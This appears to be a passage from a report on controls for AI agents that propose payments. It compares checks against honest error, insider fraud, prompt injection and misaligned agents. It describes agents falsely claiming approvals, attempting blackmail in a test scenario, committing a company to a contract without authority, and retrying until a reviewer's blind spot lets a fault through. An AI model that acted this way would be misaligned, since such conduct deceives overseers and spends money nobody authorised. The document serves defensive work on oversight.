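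Deliberate acts are sometimes no harder to catch than mistakes. In one version of its fraud standard, the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, says only that fraud "may be" harder to detect than error where it involves a sophisticated and carefully organised scheme. Many misaligned acts involve no such scheme. Agents that interfere openly, as most did in the 2026 simulation of an AI company, are easier to stop, because a loyal approver who saw such a proposal beforehand could refuse it.

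An agent's ignorance of what the reviewer misses protects the company less if the agent can try again after a rejection. If the agent that picks blindly among 20 kinds of fault may try each kind once, the chance that at least one fault gets through rises from 4% for a single attempt to about 67%, and the agent may learn which kind the reviewer misses.

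## Matching the control to the threat

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's supplier accounts. A packaging supplier emails to say it has changed banks and its last invoice is overdue. The agent proposes replacing the supplier's bank details with the ones in the email and sending $250,000 to the new account.

The proposal could be harmful for several reasons. The agent may have made an honest error by confusing two suppliers with similar names. A dishonest employee may have told the agent to make the change because the new account is theirs. An outsider may have hijacked the agent with text hidden in the email. Or the agent may be misaligned, with too strong a tendency to please suppliers. In that case the new account is genuine, but $40,000 of the invoice is for damaged goods, and the agent falsely wrote in its note that a manager had accepted them.

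An approver would see much the same proposal whether error, fraud or misalignment lay behind it. Payment fraud by outsiders is common enough that no company can ignore it. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, lists $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a supplier or manager to divert a payment.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker for the company's coding agent and lists similar causes of dangerous actions. An agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake, be manipulated by prompt injection or pursue a goal of its own, although Anthropic was not then seeing models pursue their own goals in practice. The checker is meant to block a dangerous action whatever the cause. This makes sense when deciding whether to approve a payment, because blocking a $250,000 transfer protects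 the money regardless of what the agent was trying to do. But the cause determines which evidence would expose the problem and what the company should do after blocking the payment.

Whatever the cause, the company should split the proposal in two, first verifying the new bank details and then considering the payment. Restricting payments to an approved list of accounts gives no protection if a single approval both changes the list and sends the money.

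### Four designs for the same payment

For an honest error, the best checker is someone who knows the supplier. The checker types the account number from the email without looking at the agent's entry, and software compares the two. The checker also compares the tax number in the email with the one on file, which can reveal a mix-up between suppliers with similar names. Any manager can assign this work. If the checker finds a mistake, the agent corrects it and submits a new proposal, and the company later looks for the causes of frequent mistakes.

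This check would not stop a dishonest employee who had forged the email, because the agent's entry would match the forgery. The checker needs evidence the employee could not have supplied, such as the supplier's answer when called at the phone number in the original contract. The payment system should choose the checker at random from outside the employee's department, and only once the request is final. It should also show who asked the agent to make the change, since the agent's name on the request could otherwise hide the employee's part in it. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the company should freeze the change and copy the records before the employee learns of the investigation. A supplier can also be part of the fraud, so the checker should ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived.

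A hijacked agent produces misleading records even when no employee is dishonest. The Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a hypothetical case in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and gains the agent's broad access, which allows the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent at work.

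The checker should therefore see the old account number, the new one and the amount directly from the payment system, not from the agent's description. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it would change and where the money or data would go, not just the name of a familiar service. An AI checker should not open the email, because it might follow the same hidden text. A call to the supplier would expose the false account. The company should then isolate the email and stop every instance that read it. The model itself may be sound, so the company can start new instances once it has removed the email.

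Calling the supplier does not help if the agent is misaligned in the way described above, because the supplier would confirm both the account and the amount. The checker needs to see the delivery record and know that the company disputes $40,000 of the bill. A fixed rule that limits payment to the value of accepted goods would catch this case, provided the agent cannot record the acceptance itself. The checker should be a person, or at least not another instance of the same model, which may share the agent's aim. After a rejection, the company has reason to suspend such payments by every instance and to re-examine those it has already approved. Pistillo and colleagues similarly want governments to take the continuous evaluation and monitoring they use for staff and adapt it for AI models in high-stakes work.

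A check on the supplier and amount can also miss that the task itself was unauthorised. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a contract. A checker would need to ask whether the renewal was part of the agent's job.

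| Threat | Who checks | Who assigns the checker | What the checker sees | What a rejection triggers | What the company reviews later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Someone who knows the supplier | Any manager | The email and supplier record, then the agent's entry and reasoning | A correction and a new proposal | Frequent mistakes and their causes |
| Dishonest employee | Someone outside the employee's department | The payment system, at random | Who made the request, the contract, the warehouse record and the supplier's answer by phone | A freeze and a discreet investigation | The employee's other requests |
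| Hijacked agent | A person, or a program that does not read the email | The payment system | Both account numbers and the amount, plus the supplier's answer by phone | Isolation of the email and a halt to every instance that read it | Everything those instances did afterwards |
| Misaligned agent | A person, with fixed rules as support | A system the agent cannot influence | The contract and delivery record, before the agent's note | Suspension of such payments by all instances | Earlier approvals, added up by supplier |

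### Where the designs conflict

The company has to choose a procedure before it knows which threat it faces, and a feature that protects against one threat can weaken the defence against another. A note explaining the agent's reasoning, for example, may help the checker find an honest error. If the agent writes that it found the supplier by name, the checker knows to compare the tax numbers. But if the agent is misaligned, its note may persuade the checker that a manager has accepted the damaged goods.

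Anthropic shows the automated checker for its coding agent only what the user wrote and the actions the agent attempts. It removes the agent's messages, including its reasoning, and the results its tools return. When Anthropic included this material, the checker became worse at judging overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the fuller record gives the agent's framing more room to influence the decision. But removing the material also takes away useful information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

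Whether to show the reasoning depends on how common deliberate harm is and how much it costs. Suppose showing it helps a checker catch an extra 10 of every 100 honest errors, but also leads the checker to approve an extra 30 of every 100 deliberate harmful acts. Showing the reasoning then prevents more bad payments than it lets through as long as fewer than a quarter of the bad proposals are deliberate. If a deliberate act costs ten times as much as an error, showing the reasoning is worthwhile only if fewer than about 3% are deliberate.

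A company can avoid much of this conflict by having a human checker examine the independent evidence and record a decision before opening the note. If the note mentions evidence the checker missed, such as a manager's signed acceptance of the goods, the checker can look for it in the company's records. An unsupported assertion should not turn a refusal into an approval. This order takes longer than reading the note first, and some checkers will probably read it first anyway unless the software prevents them.

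Keeping the same two people paired can help them catch errors, but it also makes collusion easier, which is why rotation helps against fraud. A checker who has handled the packaging supplier for years knows its usual prices and may remember that it changed banks only last spring. If that checker misses 5% of errors on the account and a newcomer misses 15%, bringing in the newcomer triples the number of errors that get through.

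The company could train six people to handle the account and have the payment system pick one at random. If one of the six is a dishonest employee's accomplice, the employee would get that person one time in six, instead of every time under a fixed pairing. The company would have to keep all six familiar with the supplier. Rotating among instances of one AI model would not help in the same way, and different models are only partly independent of one another.

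Explaining a rejection can help both honest and dishonest makers. An agent that confused two suppliers needs to know about the mix-up to correct it, but a dishonest employee would learn from the same explanation what to forge next time. The explanation could name the failed check, such as a mismatch between tax numbers, if the maker can fix the problem only with outside evidence. The company should not reveal how it detects suspicious patterns.

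### When to correct an agent and when to stop it

Suppose an honest agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 1% of them are wrong, and the checker catches every error. If the company stopped the agent and investigated each time, it would do so 100 times a month. At two hours each, the investigations would take 200 hours and find only mistakes. Investigators who kept finding innocent explanations would probably become less careful and might then overlook a deliberate act.

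Concealment is one sign that should change the response. If the agent says a manager accepted the goods and the manager denies it, the checker can no longer rely on the agent's statements. That is a good reason to stop the agent while someone checks whether its earlier statements were true, even though it does not prove that the agent had a harmful aim. Agents also fabricate reports for no apparent purpose.

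The value of a false statement as a sign of deliberate harm depends on how often honest mistakes also come with false statements. Suppose that over 100,000 actions, the agent makes 1,000 honest errors and 10 deliberate harmful proposals, and that false statements accompany 2% of the errors and 60% of the deliberate proposals. Stopping only when there is a false statement would lead to 26 halts, compared with 1,010 if the company stopped for every error and harmful proposal. Six of the 26 halts, or 23%, would involve a deliberate proposal, but the company would treat the other four deliberate proposals as ordinary mistakes.

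Some of those four may come from an agent that openly breaks the rules. In the 2026 simulation of an AI company, most agents that interfered with the experiment told the team. A company therefore also needs to respond to repeated breaches, whether or not the agent hides them. If the checker rejects the new bank account and the agent tries to pay the same account through another invoice, the company should stop the agent. The agent might have failed to connect the two invoices, but the company shouldn't risk $250,000 on that explanation.

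Even one attempt to change the controls is serious, because an agent paying an invoice has no ordinary reason to edit its own permissions or switch off a log. Anthropic's coding checker blocks both by default. A pattern of small errors that all favour one supplier also deserves investigation, and the company needs to look for it in its monthly totals.

In the same system, Anthropic normally lets the coding agent continue after a block, telling it the reason and instructing it to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if no one is available. Anthropic found that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and considered it impractical to end a long session each time.

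The checker also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. If an agent kept attempting such actions, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be about a 43% chance of one succeeding before the third consecutive block. The 43% figure applies only to an agent that persists, and Anthropic says Claude usually finds another way to do the job. Three attempts may be reasonable for changing a file that the user can restore, but one rejection is enough for a $250,000 payment to an account that the supplier has disowned.

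In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A request to tidy up proposed code, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Similarly, a manager who tells the agent to "sort out the packaging supplier" has not approved a new bank account. The approval should state the exact account and amount.

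Stopping the agent may not stop the payment. According to OpenAI's guide, ending a task may leave another service with a valid access token, and cancelling the token does not stop work already under way. For the supplier payment, the company would have to halt the agent, cancel its authority to pay and check whether the bank had already queued the transfer.

### Giving the agent a way to object

A company can also give an agent a legitimate alternative to breaking the rules. Wiser Human, an organisation whose founders come from risk management and software engineering, borrowed this idea from programmes for managing human insiders. Employees under pressure may be less likely to misuse their access if they can take a grievance to someone who will deal with it.

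Wiser Human tested the idea on ten models in the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study. Its mitigations included channels for escalating a problem and bulletins reminding staff of the company's rules. The models attempted blackmail in 38.7% of runs without a mitigation and in 0.85% with the most effective one. The researchers did not retrain any of the models, and the main findings held for all ten.

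In the payment example, the agent might believe that a late payment will stop deliveries and halt the factory. An escalation channel could guarantee a pause and an independent review before anyone overrides the agent's objection. The $250,000 would stay in the bank during the pause, and the agent would have less reason to invent a manager's acceptance of the goods. But the 0.85% figure is for the best of several mitigations, so it does not measure the effect of a guaranteed pause and review alone.

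The results also come from a single scenario. The original study had closed off the model's harmless options, and adding an escalation channel restored one, so the benefit may be smaller in a company where an agent can already ask a manager for help. Because recent Claude models no longer attempt blackmail in the original test, researchers would need other scenarios to test whether such channels improve those models' behaviour.

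An escalation channel helps only if the agent recognises a conflict and is willing to raise it. An agent that has confused two suppliers does not know that anything is wrong, and a hijacked agent may be following instructions that rule out objections. An agent that thinks paying suppliers in full is part of its job may see nothing to escalate. Escalations also take staff time. If the agent escalated 2% of 10,000 actions a month, staff would have 200 to review. Reviewers should examine the evidence for themselves, because the agent could use the channel to argue for a harmful payment.

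### Separated duties and limited powers

The company must also make sure the agent cannot bypass the approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system that divides the handling of an agent's actions among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a gate applies fixed rules to it, an executor carries it out only with the gate's approval, and an auditor reviews the record. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once. In the payment example, an approval for one account number would not work for any other.

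Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's actions ran directly, compared with 7.7% under the full system. Without the sandbox that confined the agent, the other controls let 30.8% of attacks through, so the sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past them. The full system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The tests involved computer tasks such as reading and changing files, so the percentages do not predict how well a similar system would handle payments.

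Jing's results suggest that a company should limit what the agent can reach as well as requiring approval. If the agent can reach the bank only through the payment system, and that system rejects unverified accounts, a mistaken approval of the agent's note does less damage. The results do not show how well one AI model checks another, because the gate followed fixed rules and the study excluded collusion between agents.

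Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also limits what an agent can do. An agent should have no more than two of three powers in a session: processing material from untrusted sources, using private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. If it needs all three, it should be supervised, such as by a person's approval or another reliable check. Despite its name, this is not a two-person rule, because "two" refers to the agent's powers and not to the people who approve its actions.

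The agent in the payment example has all three powers, since it reads outside email, uses the company's accounts and sends money. The company could divide the job so that one agent reads the emails and fills in a form with only the supplier's name, account number and amount. Another agent, which never sees the emails, would use the form to prepare the payment. Hidden text would then be unlikely to reach the agent that can send money. But if the text hijacked the first agent, that agent could put the criminal's account number on the form, so someone would still have to call the supplier.

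Meta designed the rule to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says it is not sufficient against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also does little about misalignment. An agent that reads only trusted company records, but can change accounts and make payments, satisfies the rule and can still overpay a supplier. Meta also notes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user confirms a warning without reading it.

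### Two-person checks in the EU AI Act

European law will require two people to check certain AI outputs, mainly to prevent error. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text, both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither the rule nor its reasoning extends to payments such as the $250,000 transfer.

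Recital 73 in the Act's preamble explains the purpose, citing the "significant consequences" that an incorrect match can have for a person. For example, a shop might turn away an innocent customer because the system has mistaken them for a known thief. Two people who compare the images separately are more likely to notice the mistake, although a blurred image could mislead both.

The rule is much less suited to stopping a dishonest operator who wants to act on a false match. The operator may be one of the two people, and both may work for the same organisation. Article 14(5) does not require that someone else choose the second person or that anyone investigate when the two disagree. Recital 73 says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Such logs could show that both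 people approved the match, but not how carefully they checked it.

The requirement also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Mistakes in these areas can be especially serious because a false match could lead to an arrest. The exception allows lawmakers to decide that the delay or extra staff would be too great a burden.

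The rule will not take effect until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed it from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The cost of preparing for the worst threat

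Treating every proposal as if it came from a misaligned agent or a dishonest employee would make honest errors harder to find or more expensive to correct, because the company would withhold the agent's reasoning, replace experienced checkers and halt after every mistake. The argument for doing so is that the cause is unknown when a proposal arrives, and that a control strong enough to stop deliberate harm should also stop accidents, as Sandia's engineers expected of their nuclear safeguards. Some controls do work against both. For example, a phone call to the supplier catches a mistyped account number as well as a criminal's.

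Whether the full procedure is worth its cost also depends on the amount at stake. Suppose it takes $150 of staff time. For a $250,000 payment, the procedure is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the money by more than 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,700. For a $200 payment, it would have to reduce the chance by more than 75 percentage points. Applying it to 10,000 payments a month would cost $1.5 million a month in staff time, and suppliers might also hold back deliveries while they waited for their money.

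Checking everything can also make each check less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

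The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee spending the company's money. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. OpenAI's guide warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push people towards less controlled alternatives. If a company requires a phone call for every $200 payment, its staff may stop making the calls.

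People seem to pay more attention when a decision is less routine. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of this gap probably exists because plans are matters of taste and most individual actions are harmless. Even so, the gap suggests that a company should save human approval for a few important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

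The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance go further, advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would not let an agent change bank details or send $250,000. The agent could still collect the documents, but an employee would enter the change and propose the payment, and a colleague would approve both. The company would save less time than it hoped, but it would no longer depend on its checkers to stop the agent from sending the money. The employee might still rely on documents that the agent had chosen badly.

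If the company does let the agent propose large payments, it can combine most of the four designs. The payment system holds the $250,000 and chooses a checker at random from the six people who know the supplier, leaving out anyone from the department that made the request. The checker compares the contract with the delivery record, calls the supplier and writes down a decision before reading the agent's note. If the agent has confused two suppliers, it corrects the entry and tries again. If its note describes an acceptance that never happened, the company suspends large payments by every instance of the agent and investigates. A $200 payment to an account that someone has already verified needs only the fixed rules and an automated check, as long as someone reviews each supplier's total at the end of the month.
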